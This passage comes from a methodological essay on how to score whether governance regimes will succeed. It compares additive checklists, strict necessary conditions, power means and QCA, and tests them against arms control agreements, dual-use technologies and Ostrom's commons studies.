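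Dul also allows a claim of necessity to stand despite rare exceptions that nobody can explain. Vis and Dul (2018), in *Analyzing Relationships of Necessity Not Just in Kind But Also in Degree*, cite an earlier suggestion that up to 5% of cases may be counterexamples, which is one case among twenty past regimes. An analyst who accepts exceptions should also soften the verdict from "ruled out" to "very probably ruled out".

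### Where to set the minimum

Nothing so far justifies setting the invented treaty's minimum at 0.5. In the fuzzy-set version of QCA that Vis and Dul describe, 0.5 is the point where a case is neither in nor out of a category. This makes it a natural default, but it doesn't show that a regime needs that much of any factor. The treaty passes if the consensus minimum is 0.1 or lower and fails if it is higher.

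A strict minimum also lets a tiny difference in one rating decide the verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, a treaty rated 1, 1 and 0.49 fails while one rated 0.5 on all three factors passes, although their averages are 0.83 and 0.5. This matters because ratings contain errors. Suppose a treaty's true level is 0.6 on all three factors, and the rating errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15. Each rating then has about a 25% chance of falling below 0.5, and the chance that at least one does is about 58%. With six such factors it would be about 83%. The average of the three ratings falls below 0.5 only about 12% of the time. An analyst might still accept this many false rejections if relying on an unsound regime would be disastrous.

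A better minimum would come from the mechanism. In the reciprocity example, the chance of detection had to exceed 20% when the gain from cheating was small and 60% when it was large, so the minimum for verifiability should rise with the temptation to cheat. The bottleneck table suggests that it should also rise with the degree of success the analyst has in mind. Both are reasons not to use a single minimum for all factors and technologies. If neither theory nor data settles the level, the analyst can at least report the range of minimums over which the verdict holds.

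### Multiplying probabilities

A rating describes how much of a factor a regime has. An analyst who is unsure whether the factor will reach its minimum can express that uncertainty as a probability. Suppose three conditions are necessary and each has a 70% chance of being met. The chance that all three are met depends on how the conditions are related. If they are independent, it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If they are always either all met or all unmet, it is 70%. If no two of them ever fail at the same time, it is only 10%, because the three 30% chances of failure add up to 90%.

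In governance, the conditions may well be related. A frightening accident, for example, could persuade governments that a technology is dangerous and also make them more willing to admit inspectors. The general method is to multiply conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. If consensus has a 70% chance, verifiability an 85% chance given consensus, and full participation a 90% chance given both, the chance of all three is about 54%. This is an upper limit on the chance of success, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If two-thirds of the regimes that meet all the conditions succeed, the chance of success is about 36%.

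In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50% for each stage, his chance of winning came to about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, used this forecast to illustrate what he named the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look very unlikely by dividing it into stages and multiplying their probabilities. Yudkowsky objects to the reasoning. The failed forecast alone proves little, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

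According to Yudkowsky, people who reason this way tend to estimate each stage without assuming that the earlier ones went well. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. They are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, which matters a great deal in a long list, because ten stages at 80% each give 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%. And they overlook other ways the event could happen, which make some of the stages unnecessary.

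An analyst of treaties could make the same mistake by dividing conditions too finely. Suppose verifiability has a 70% chance of being adequate. If the analyst splits it into detecting suspicious sites, getting access to them and interpreting what inspectors find, then gives each an 80% chance and treats them as independent, the overall estimate drops to 51%. An inspectorate that can already find hidden sites is probably better than average at the other two tasks, so their chances should be higher than 80%.

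Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate when every condition is necessary and each probability assumes the earlier conditions are met. If a regime could also succeed by a route that doesn't need all the conditions, the analyst has to add the chance that the main route fails and the other succeeds. For example, if the main route has a 34% chance of success and the other has a 20% chance when the main route fails, the total is about 47%. As a check, the analyst can estimate the chance of success directly, without stages, and look for the reason if the two figures are far apart.

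## Scoring rules between adding and requiring everything

Averaging the invented treaty's ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 gives 0.6, while taking the lowest gives 0.1. A formula called the power mean gives both results and everything in between, depending on an exponent, p, that the analyst chooses. For three equally weighted factors,

score = [(verifiability^p + number of actors^p + consensus^p) / 3]^(1/p)

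The analyst raises each rating to the power p, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the score approaches the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three ratings. With p = −1, the score is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the ratings' reciprocals. As p falls without limit, the score approaches the lowest rating.

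| Exponent | Name | Treaty's score | Lowest consensus rating that can still reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary average | 0.60 | 0 |
| Near 0 | Geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.125 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Falling without limit | Lowest rating | 0.10 | 0.5 |

The exponent determines how hard it is to make up for a weak factor. The treaty's verifiability rating is nine times its consensus rating. With the ordinary average, an equal gain in verifiability offsets a tiny loss of consensus. With the geometric mean, the gain must be nine times as large as the loss, and with the harmonic mean, 81 times as large.

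The last column of the table assumes perfect ratings on the other two factors. It shows that anyone who picks an exponent below 1 may also be setting a minimum for every factor, perhaps without meaning to. For example, at a pass mark of 0.5, the geometric mean rejects every treaty with a consensus rating below 0.125.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the power mean to combine an AI system's scores in different areas of ability, and calls p a "compensability exponent". The paper plots the combined score over a range of exponents, and a treaty analyst could do the same. The invented treaty passes if p is above about 0.4 and fails if it is below. The right exponent depends on how the factors work together, so it can't be worked out from the formula alone.

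### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) moved along this range in 2010, when it changed how it calculates its Human Development Index. The index scores countries from 0 to 1 on health, education and income, and it went from being the ordinary average of the three scores to being their geometric mean. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2010* (2010) explained that poor performance in any dimension would now show directly, that "there is no longer perfect substitutability across dimensions", and that the new index captured how well rounded a country's performance was. Francisco Rodríguez, who worked on the report, explained in NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that the less a country has of something, the more it should gain from an improvement.

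Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, argued for going back to the ordinary average. If a country scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and the first score rises to 0.8, its ordinary average rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Its geometric mean stays at 0, even though UNDP had said that no change in any dimension should go unnoticed.

Zimbabwe came close to this in 2010. Its income was barely above the minimum on UNDP's scale, so its income score was about 0.01. Anand cites a calculation by the economist Martin Ravallion that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo.

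Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, also calculated how much extra income would make up for losing one year of life expectancy. It was $0.51 per person in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. When the income score is close to zero, very little extra income raises the index as much as a year of life does. The new formula lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

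NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a reply to Rodríguez, agreed that the old formula's perfect substitution was dubious but objected that the new formula sharply lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The order of the countries hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between the two versions, which fits Dawes's finding that different formulas usually rank cases alike. But whether a case meets a pass mark depends on its score, and the scores did change.

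Some of this criticism doesn't apply to treaties. Anand mainly objects on the moral ground that a year of life should count the same in a poor country as in a rich one. Nobody values verifiability for its own sake, so it may be right to give it less credit where consensus is missing. The problem with scores near zero does apply. If an analyst lowers the treaty's consensus rating from 0.1 to 0.05, the ordinary average falls only from 0.60 to 0.58, but the geometric mean falls from 0.42 to 0.33. Few people rating by eye could tell whether 0.1 or 0.05 is correct.

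### Kremer's O-ring model

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gives a reason to multiply scores. It models production as a set of tasks that must all go well for the product to have its full value. The title refers to the part that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker's quality is the average share of the product's value that survives that worker's task, and the model multiplies these shares. Three workers with qualities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would leave 7.2% of the value.

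A quality of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a guaranteed loss of 5% of its value. Multiplying can therefore make sense even when the numbers aren't probabilities, as long as they are shares of something. A consensus rating of 0.1 would have to mean that the regime achieves a tenth of what it would with full consensus. Analysts who rate treaties informally rarely mean anything that exact.

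For a fixed number of factors, the product ranks regimes in the same order as the geometric mean, but the product shrinks as the list gets longer. Three ratings of 0.8 multiply to 0.51 and six multiply to 0.26, while the geometric mean is 0.8 in both cases. An analyst who multiplies therefore needs a lower pass mark for a longer list.

In Kremer's model, improving one task raises output more when the other tasks go well. Suppose verifiability rises by 0.1. If the other two ratings are 0.8 and 0.9, the product rises by 0.072. If they are 0.8 and 0.1, as in the invented treaty, it rises by 0.008. The ordinary average rises by 0.033 in both cases. If regimes work like Kremer's factories, better inspection technology does the most good where states already agree on the limits.

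The model assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one. The comparison with regimes is weakest here, because several mediocre ways of watching a rival may be good enough together.

Economists also use the lowest-rating rule, which they call a Leontief structure. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) applies it to work made up of interdependent steps. In the paper's model, the gains from automation depend on both how many steps AI can do and how those steps are grouped. The power mean can't represent groups because it applies one exponent to every factor. An analyst who thinks that only some factors can replace each other needs a mixed design.

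### Minimums first, points afterwards

The simplest mixed design sets a minimum for some or all factors and averages the ratings of the regimes that meet them. Suppose the minimum is 0.3 on each factor and the pass mark for the average is 0.5. The invented treaty fails the minimum on consensus, where it rates 0.1. A treaty rated 0.4 on every factor meets the minimums, but its average is too low. A treaty rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.35 passes both tests.

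The minimums can be lower than under a strict rule because the required average still excludes regimes that are mediocre on every factor. Lower minimums reduce false rejections, but they also accept some regimes that are weak on a necessary factor. For the earlier example of a treaty with a true level of 0.6 on every factor, requiring at least 0.3 on each factor and an average of at least 0.5 cuts the rate of false rejections from about 58% to about 15%.

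The analyst can also set minimums for only some factors. Having few actors is mostly a stand-in for full participation, so it might earn points without having a minimum, while verifiability and consensus each have one. A tiny difference in one rating can still decide the verdict, as it can under a strict rule.

### Substitutes inside a requirement

Several things may be able to meet one need. Parties to a treaty must be able to observe one another, and they might do it with satellites, inspectors or informants. Suppose the ratings for these are 0.7, 0 and 0.3. If the treaty needed all three methods, it would fail for lack of inspectors. If any one method is enough, the highest rating counts, and 0.7 clears a minimum of 0.5. (The power mean approaches the highest rating as p rises without limit, so "any one will do" lies at the opposite end of its range from "all are needed".)

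The methods can also reinforce one another. If satellites have a 50% chance of catching a violation, inspectors 40% and informants 30%, and the chances are independent, a violation escapes all three only 21% of the time, so together they catch 79%. In the earlier reciprocity example, detection had to exceed 60% when cheating was very tempting. The three methods together meet that requirement, though none does alone.

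The Human Development Index requires some achievement in each of health, education and income, but lets two indicators substitute for each other within education. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use the geometric mean across the three dimensions and the ordinary average for the two education indicators. In Benin, children could expect 10.4 years of schooling, which scores 0.578, while adults had had 3.2 years on average, which scores 0.213, so the education score is 0.396. UNDP lets these indicators compensate for each other because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to enrol all their children. The geometric mean of Benin's scores for education, health (0.628) and income (0.550) gives an index of 0.515.

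Satellites here are what Ide and Mello (2022), in *QCA in International Relations*, call a SUIN condition. They are sufficient but unnecessary for meeting a need that is necessary but insufficient for the outcome.

### Several routes to success

Regimes might also succeed through more than one combination of conditions. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie called the parts of such combinations INUS conditions. Each is an "insufficient but necessary part" of a combination that is itself "unnecessary but sufficient" for the result. Ide and Mello note that most results from qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) contain such conditions, because single factors rarely bring about an outcome alone.

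For a small example, reduce each factor to present or absent and suppose that

success = (verifiability AND consensus) OR (few actors AND consensus)

States that agree on limits can keep to them either because they can check on one another or because they are so few that they can settle disputes directly. Verifiability is therefore an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is sufficient but unnecessary for success. The combination here is verifiability and consensus, but a regime can also succeed with consensus and few actors. A successful regime without verifiability therefore doesn't show that verifiability never matters.

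Consensus is part of both routes. Dul, Vis and Goertz (2018) point out in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA) Does Exactly What It Should Do* that a factor in every sufficient combination is necessary for the outcome. The rule can therefore be written as consensus AND (verifiability OR few actors), where consensus is required and either verifiability or few actors can meet the second requirement.

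Adding a third route, verifiability AND few actors, makes any two factors enough. No factor is then necessary, and each is an INUS condition. This is the same rule as the yes-or-no checklist that passes a regime with two ticks out of three. The invented treaty has verifiability and few actors but no consensus, so it passes only if that third route exists.

### How QCA finds the routes

Researchers use QCA to look for such routes in past cases. They first code each condition in each case as present or absent, or as a degree between 0 and 1. They test whether any single condition is necessary, then build a truth table with one row for each possible combination of conditions. Three conditions make eight rows and five make 32. This table has 19 invented regimes.

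| Verifiability | Few actors | Consensus | Regimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Succeeded |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2 | Succeeded |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 | Succeeded |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0 | Unknown |
| No | No | Yes | 0 | Unknown |
| Yes | No | No | 3 | Failed |
| No | Yes | No | 2 | Failed |
| No | No | No | 5 | Failed |

If two successful rows differ in only one condition, that condition made no difference and drops out. Regimes with verifiability and consensus succeeded whether or not they had few actors, so those two rows merge into "verifiability AND consensus". Regimes with few actors and consensus succeeded whether or not they had verifiability, which gives "few actors AND consensus". These are the two routes in the formula above.

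Two measures describe how well a solution fits. Consistency is how reliably a combination of conditions goes with success, and it is perfect for both routes here. Coverage is the share of successful regimes that a route accounts for. Verifiability with consensus covers six of the nine successful regimes, few actors with consensus covers seven, and four regimes fit both.

Each condition that researchers add creates more empty rows, and they must decide how to treat them. A "conservative" solution uses only the rows with cases. A "parsimonious" solution lets the software assume outcomes for empty rows if that makes the answer simpler. In this table, assuming that consensus alone brings success would reduce both routes to "consensus", even though nobody has observed a case with consensus alone. For an "intermediate" solution, researchers decide which assumptions are plausible. Someone who expects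 verifiability and few actors to help would probably reject the assumption that consensus alone is enough.

The invented treaty belongs in the other empty row. If a regime like it succeeded and a regime with only consensus failed, the table would match the two-out-of-three checklist perfectly. If both failed, consensus would be necessary. The 19 cases fit both rules equally well, even though all nine successes had consensus.

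Testing conditions one at a time can also miss an either-or condition that is necessary. Verifiability was present in 67% of the successes and few actors in 78%, so neither passes the usual 90% test for necessity. But every success had at least one of them, so "verifiability or few actors" passes. Thiem (2015), in *Standards of Good Practice and the Methodology of Necessary Conditions*, reports that two leading methodologists advise against treating such a condition as necessary unless a single broader concept unites its parts, and replies that logic doesn't require such a concept.

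The dispute affects results because a standard QCA procedure rules out assumptions that contradict a necessary condition. If "verifiability or few actors" counts as necessary, researchers can't assume that consensus alone is enough for success. If consensus also counts as necessary, they can't assume success for the treaty's row either, which leaves only the conservative solution. When Thiem reanalysed published studies and allowed either-or conditions, the procedure blocked every simplifying assumption for 29 of 32 outcomes. Ide and Mello found 43 QCA studies in international relations journals up to 2020, including some on compliance with international rules.

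### Broad and narrow factors

An analyst who requires inspectors will reject a treaty that relies on satellites, while one who requires some means of observation will accept it. Both apply a necessary condition, but the broader one lets satellites substitute for inspectors. As Thiem notes, if something is necessary, then "that or anything else" is necessary too, so an analyst can keep broadening a true requirement without making it false.

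At the extreme, an analyst might require only one factor, "favourable conditions", and measure it by averaging verifiability, number of actors and consensus. This rule is nominally a necessary condition with a minimum level, but it works as an additive checklist with a pass mark.

A checklist can also contain a hidden requirement. Consensus covers agreement on the danger and agreement on the limits, and a group can have one without the other, as Vermeer found among genetic engineers. If agreement on the danger rates 0.9 and agreement on the limits 0.1, an analyst who averages them enters 0.5 for consensus, while one who thinks both are needed enters the lower rating, 0.1. With 0.5 for each of the other factors, the first analyst's total is 0.5 and the second's is 0.37. Both analysts use the same checklist, weights and pass mark, but only the first passes the regime.

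Two things belong in one factor if each can substitute for the other. Satellites can count missile silos about as well as inspectors can, so "satellites or inspectors" is a sensible factor for a treaty on missile silos. It is a bad factor for a treaty on biological weapons, because satellites can't see what a laboratory is growing.

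## What past regimes say about the two rules

Most past regimes can't show which rule is better, because both rules give the same result for them. Three yes-or-no factors make eight combinations. A checklist that requires at least two factors passes four of them, while a strict rule that requires all three passes only one. The rules disagree only about the three combinations with exactly two factors. Five of the 19 invented regimes in the earlier table have one of these combinations.

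Among these cases, successes are more informative than failures, because one clear success without a factor shows that the factor isn't necessary. If a regime with two factors fails, the checklist's prediction is wrong, but its defenders can say that it only predicts what usually happens, or that something outside the list caused the failure.

A regime that failed with all three factors present counts against the checklist, which predicts success in that case, but not against the strict rule, under which the factors are necessary for success but don't guarantee it. A regime that succeeded with one factor or none counts against both rules.

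Much the same holds for ratings between 0 and 1. If the minimum for each factor equals the pass mark for the average, any regime that meets every minimum also reaches the pass mark. The two rules therefore disagree only about regimes that reach the pass mark but have at least one rating below the minimum.

### Arms control agreements

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient rules on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. By their coding, 29 were at least partly successful, six failed, three were short-lived, three collapsed after the Cold War and three had unknown results. They record each agreement's legal status, type of rule and motive, but they don't rate verifiability, number of actors or consensus. The table below gives ratings for eight agreements, inferred from the case histories. The outcomes are Scharre and Lamberth's, but the other columns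 are one plausible reading that another analyst could dispute.

| Agreement | Verifiable by some means | Few necessary actors | Consensus on limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian limits on nuclear weapons and launchers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Successful |
| Naval treaties on fleet size, 1922–1936 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Short-lived |
| Ban on expanding bullets, 1899 | Yes | No | Yes | Successful on the battlefield |
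| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | No | Yes | Successful |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | No | Yes | Generally successful |
| Rules for submarine warfare, 1930 and 1936 | Yes | No | Yes, on paper | Failed |
| Proposed ban on submarines, 1921–1922 | Yes | Yes | No | Never ratified |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | No | Yes | Generally successful |

The US–Soviet treaties show that strengths can compensate for some weaknesses, but not that any two of the three factors are enough. Scharre and Lamberth consider simple, clear rules essential to arms control, yet these treaties had complicated rules and still worked. They explain this partly by the low number of actors, since only two parties had to agree, which helped make up for the lack of simplicity. They also point out that the treaties covered weapons in peacetime, when states are under less pressure to break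 the rules. But simplicity isn't one of the three factors, and the treaties had all three.

Later events are more informative. The treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles succeeded during the Cold War and, in Scharre and Lamberth's words, "collapsed in multipolar world". Satellites could still detect missiles, but more states now mattered. This suggests that verifiability couldn't substitute for having few actors. The evidence is weak, though, because the two original parties may also have come to want different things.

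The naval treaties had all three factors. The five parties to the 1922 treaty wanted to avoid an expensive arms race. The treaty had no verification provision, perhaps because each party could see the others building battleships. It still didn't last. The treaty would have passed under either rule, but only an analyst using the checklist would have forecast success.

#### Many actors, with the other two factors present

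Four of the agreements have verifiability and consensus but not few actors, and three of those succeeded. Two of the three, the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, had no formal verification. Scharre and Lamberth argue that what matters is whether states can observe compliance, by whatever means. Their argument works for these two bans because both forbid using a weapon in war, and an army can usually tell what has wounded its soldiers. The bans therefore show that a regime can succeed without inspectors, but not that it can succeed without verifiability.

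Two past regimes count against the claim that a regime needs few actors. The ban on using expanding bullets in battle held even though many armies could have used them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states. These cases support treating few actors as a stand-in for full participation. The bullet ban also suggests that even full participation isn't always needed, because one army that uses expanding bullets doesn't gain enough to make every other army do the same.

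The rules for submarine warfare had the same three ratings and failed. Sinking a ship is hardly secret, and governments had signed the rules, but practical realities made them hard to follow once war came. In QCA, this is a contradictory row, where the same conditions occur with opposite outcomes. It usually means an important condition is missing, and the obvious candidate is military value. Armies probably gave up little when they renounced expanding bullets, and the laser ban still lets them dazzle an enemy temporarily. Following the submarine rules in wartime would have meant giving up much more.

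Suppose the analyst adds low military value as a fourth factor and requires any three of the four. The bans on bullets and lasers pass with three, and the submarine rules fail with two. The US–Soviet limits also pass with three, despite the very high military value of nuclear weapons. But a mixed rule that requires verifiability, consensus, and either few actors or low military value gives the same verdicts. These cases therefore suggest that few actors and low military value can substitute for each other, but they don't show whether anything can substitute for verifiability or consensus. The fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the analyst added the fourth factor after the outcomes were known.

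Chemical weapons also show why detecting a violation may not be enough, because detection restrains a government only if someone is willing and able to respond. Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol came into force, several major powers declared that it would stop binding them if another state broke it. In the Second World War, Germany used poison gas extensively, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. Bashar al-Assad later used it against Syrians without fear of retribution.

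#### No consensus, with the other two factors present

Real examples of the invented treaty's combination are scarce, but the proposed ban on submarines comes close. The conference of 1921–1922 that limited battleships also considered banning submarines but did not do so. Presumably the same governments could have watched each other's shipyards for both kinds of vessel. They lacked agreement, which fits the view that consensus is necessary. But this argument is nearly circular, because the failure to ratify is both the evidence that consensus was missing and the outcome that the missing consensus is supposed to explain.

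A better example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes in its study of five international security agreements. Iran and six other countries negotiated the deal, which gave international inspectors extensive access. Iran accepted the limits in exchange for relief from sanctions, so it didn't have to agree that its programme was dangerous. The deal took effect in 2016, and inspectors reported that Iran was complying. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran then began to reduce its compliance.

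The Iran nuclear deal better supports the view that a regime can't succeed without consensus. It appeared to be working in 2017, but by 2020 it had broken down over a disagreement about what its limits should cover. The American government objected that they didn't go far enough and left out Iran's ballistic missiles. Still, a bargain involving sanctions did restrain Iran for a while, which is more than we would expect from the strict rule.

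#### Weak verifiability

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, all of which a state can do in secret. It has no formal inspection process. Scharre and Lamberth code it as "generally successful, with some exceptions", the same wording they use for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspectors. If verification made a large difference, one might expect the codes to differ.

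Wasil and colleagues conclude that the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification "has undermined its effectiveness". They note that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a party, and that the world learned of this from defectors. Scharre and Lamberth judge the convention by how far states in general have held back, while Wasil and colleagues ask whether it could catch a major violator, so the two studies don't really disagree about the facts.

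The convention is less useful for choosing between the rules than either reading suggests. It has many necessary actors and poor verifiability, leaving only consensus in its favour, so under both rules it should have failed. Whether it did or not, the outcome can't show which rule is better. It can do so only if an analyst treats the convention as mainly a bargain between Washington and Moscow, which would give it few actors as well as consensus. But one of those two states was cheating on a large scale, so it would be odd to call the convention a success, and the case then favours the strict rule.

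Inspectors don't guarantee detection either. An Iranian opposition group, not the International Atomic Energy Agency, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Since informants played such a large part in both cases, formal verification may make less difference to detection than it appears to. It may matter more after a disclosure, as in Iran, where the agency could send inspectors, who confirmed that the country had broken its obligations.

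New START, the treaty on American and Russian nuclear forces, is a partial test of what happens when inspections stop. Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Both governments said they would continue to respect the treaty's numerical limits. Countries may keep to such limits for a time without inspections, but each side found it harder to confirm that the other was doing so.

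### Four technologies

Vermeer compares four technologies on a short list of characteristics, two of which are rough substitutes for factors used here. Controllable physical assets make a technology easier to verify, and high barriers to developing it tend to keep the number of actors low. The last row of this table summarises the accompanying histories and isn't part of Vermeer's comparison.

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Genetic engineering | Internet | Encryption products |
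|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical assets that can be controlled | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | No | Falling over time | No |
| Risks to safety or security | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus on norms | Yes | Strong in the 1970s, weaker later | Yes | At first |

Neither nuclear technology nor the internet helps much in choosing between the two rules. Nuclear technology has all the favourable features and a fairly good record. Only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, and one of those later gave them up. The internet had no obvious security risks when it began, so governing it mostly meant agreeing on technical standards.

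Genetic engineering looks more promising. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Leading researchers worried that modified microbes might cause cancer and asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments. By one participant's account, everyone did. In 1975, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the experiments under restrictions. The barriers to the research were low, so an analyst who takes low barriers to mean many actors would count this as a success with two of the three factors.

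But low barriers don't always mean many actors. Vermeer describes the researchers involved as a relatively small community, so the moratorium may have had all three factors. It was also temporary, and scientists knew they would probably be able to resume their experiments, so complying was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a technology for good.

Human germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants inherit, went differently. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. The work violated Chinese regulations and went ahead despite earlier calls for a moratorium. Other researchers had known about it and had not stopped it. The physical materials were as controllable as before and the barriers were still low, but the consensus was weaker. The case doesn't isolate the effect of consensus, however, because more people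 also had a stake in the research, commercial interests were larger, and ethical disagreements had joined the technical ones.

Consensus on encryption formed and was later lost. In 1979 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had tried to restrict research on cryptography, began discussing its concerns with academics, and they agreed on limited review of research. Over the next two decades, the government restricted exports of strong encryption while banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on it. The agreement broke down. In a 1996 report, the National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within a few years.

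Encryption had neither controllable assets nor high barriers, so losing consensus took it from one factor to none. Under both rules, it would have counted as ungovernable from the start. The controls did work for a time, which counts against both rules, though determined users could get strong encryption anyway. The collapse of the controls suggests that consensus mattered, but demand for encryption was growing at the same time and may have destroyed both the consensus and the controls.

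These cases are also hard to combine with the arms control list because the standards of success differ. Vermeer counts germline editing as a governance failure because someone broke the rules and caused a bad outcome. Scharre and Lamberth might have called the same record generally successful with an exception. The Biological Weapons Convention and most of the other arms control successes would be failures by Vermeer's standard.

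### Fisheries, forests and irrigation systems

Treaties are too few for much statistical analysis, but there are thousands of villages that share a forest or an irrigation canal. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how some of them avoid ruining what they share. In 1990 she proposed eight design principles, which later researchers split into eleven:

- clear boundaries around the group of users
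- clear boundaries around the resource
- rules that suit local conditions
- benefits in proportion to what each user contributes
- a say for users in changing the rules
- monitoring
- monitors who answer to the users
- penalties that increase with the offence
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- freedom from government interference in organising
- several layers of organisation that fit together

Only monitoring closely matches one of the three factors. The studies are still useful because they test whether the features of a regime have additive effects or whether each is necessary.

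Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, coded 69 published case studies: 25 of forests, 24 of irrigation systems and 20 of fisheries. They counted a case as successful if the resource had not deteriorated and the users had no serious problems with conflict or trust. Of the 69 cases, 39 succeeded and 30 failed. The successful cases averaged 8.7 principles and the failed cases 4.3.

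The difference in averages can't show which of the two rules is right. It is consistent with an additive checklist, but it would also appear if most of the principles were necessary, because successes would then have nearly all of them and failures would have fewer.

The average of 8.7 also doesn't prove that regimes can succeed without some of the principles. The coders couldn't determine 117 of the 759 entries, or about 15%. The published totals show that the averages count only the principles the coders could confirm, so a successful regime with nine confirmed principles may have had all eleven.

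The irrigation systems give better evidence. Of those with fewer than six of the eleven principles confirmed, 30% succeeded. Since there were only 24 systems, at least three must have succeeded to give that percentage. Those three had at least 18 unconfirmed entries between them, but the coders left only 15 entries blank for all the irrigation systems. At least three of the unconfirmed entries must therefore be principles that were absent, not just missing from the data. If the published figures are right, the eleven principles can't all be necessary.

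#### The combinations

Baggio and colleagues then used QCA to find which principles go together in successful cases. The method needs complete information, and only 27 of the 69 cases had it. They found four combinations that led to success. Four principles appeared in most of them: clear boundaries around the resource, proportional benefits, accountable monitors and cheap dispute settlement. The combinations added the following to these four.

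| Combination | Other principles it includes |
|---|---|
| 1 | User boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, monitoring, increasing penalties, layers of organisation |
| 2 | User boundaries, a say in the rules, monitoring, freedom to organise, layers of organisation |
| 3 | User boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say in the rules, increasing penalties, freedom to organise |
| 4 | User boundaries, a say in the rules, monitoring, increasing penalties, freedom to organise, layers of organisation |

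This looks like one of the mixed designs, with a required core and some room for substitution around it. Even monitoring is absent from the third combination. But there isn't much room, since each combination has about nine or ten of the eleven principles. A simple checklist with a pass mark of nine would accept all of them. It would also accept many other sets of nine, and we can't tell from the data whether those would work, because eleven yes-or-no principles make 2,048 combinations and 27 cases can cover at most 27 of them.

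The results by type of resource are stricter. For irrigation and forests, one successful combination lacked only layers of organisation, and the other lacked only a say in the rules. Fisheries needed all eleven. But at most seven fishery cases can have had complete data, because in the other 13 the coders couldn't tell whether monitors answered to the users. Baggio and colleagues urge particular caution about fisheries.

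Among the 27 cases with complete data, most failures lacked accountable monitors, increasing penalties, rules that suit local conditions and proportional benefits. Baggio and colleagues call the last two the linchpin of success. To check the results, they repeated the analysis twice with all 69 cases, treating every unknown principle first as absent and then as present. This made them less confident in any particular combination of principles, and successes and failures were much less sharply divided than in the complete cases.

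The article's text and one of its tables appear inconsistent on how well the most complete regimes did. According to the text, cases with ten or eleven principles always succeeded. The table gives success rates for cases with more than nine principles, which should be the same cases, as 86% for irrigation, 100% for fisheries and 83% for forests. The text may be referring only to the complete cases, or the table may use a different cut-off, but the main text doesn't explain the difference. If the table is right, at least one irrigation system and one forest failed with ten or more principles, so having nearly all of them wasn't sufficient for success in these data, as the text implies it was.

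In *An iterative approach to case study analysis*, Barnett, Baggio and colleagues (2016) looked more closely at nine cases that did not seem to fit the expected link between the principles and success. They warn that missing data limit large comparisons of this kind and that reducing a written case study to numbers loses important information.

#### Later studies

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by collecting their own data. Vallury, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the institutional foundations of adaptive water governance in South India*, studied 50 villages with shared irrigation systems. Highly successful villages had an average of 7.9 principles, moderately successful ones 6.5 and the least successful 5.7. The sample is lopsided, with 37 highly successful villages and only six in the least successful group. All 50 villages had worked with a non-profit organisation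 that helps farmers write their rules.

Vallury and colleagues conclude that eight of the principles are necessary, because all eight appear in every combination their analysis found. They can't all be necessary in the strict sense, because the highly successful villages averaged 7.9 principles, and the average would be at least 8 if each village had all eight. The combinations also account for only about 37% to 45% of the success in the sample, so a principle that appears in every combination could still be missing from many of the remaining successes.

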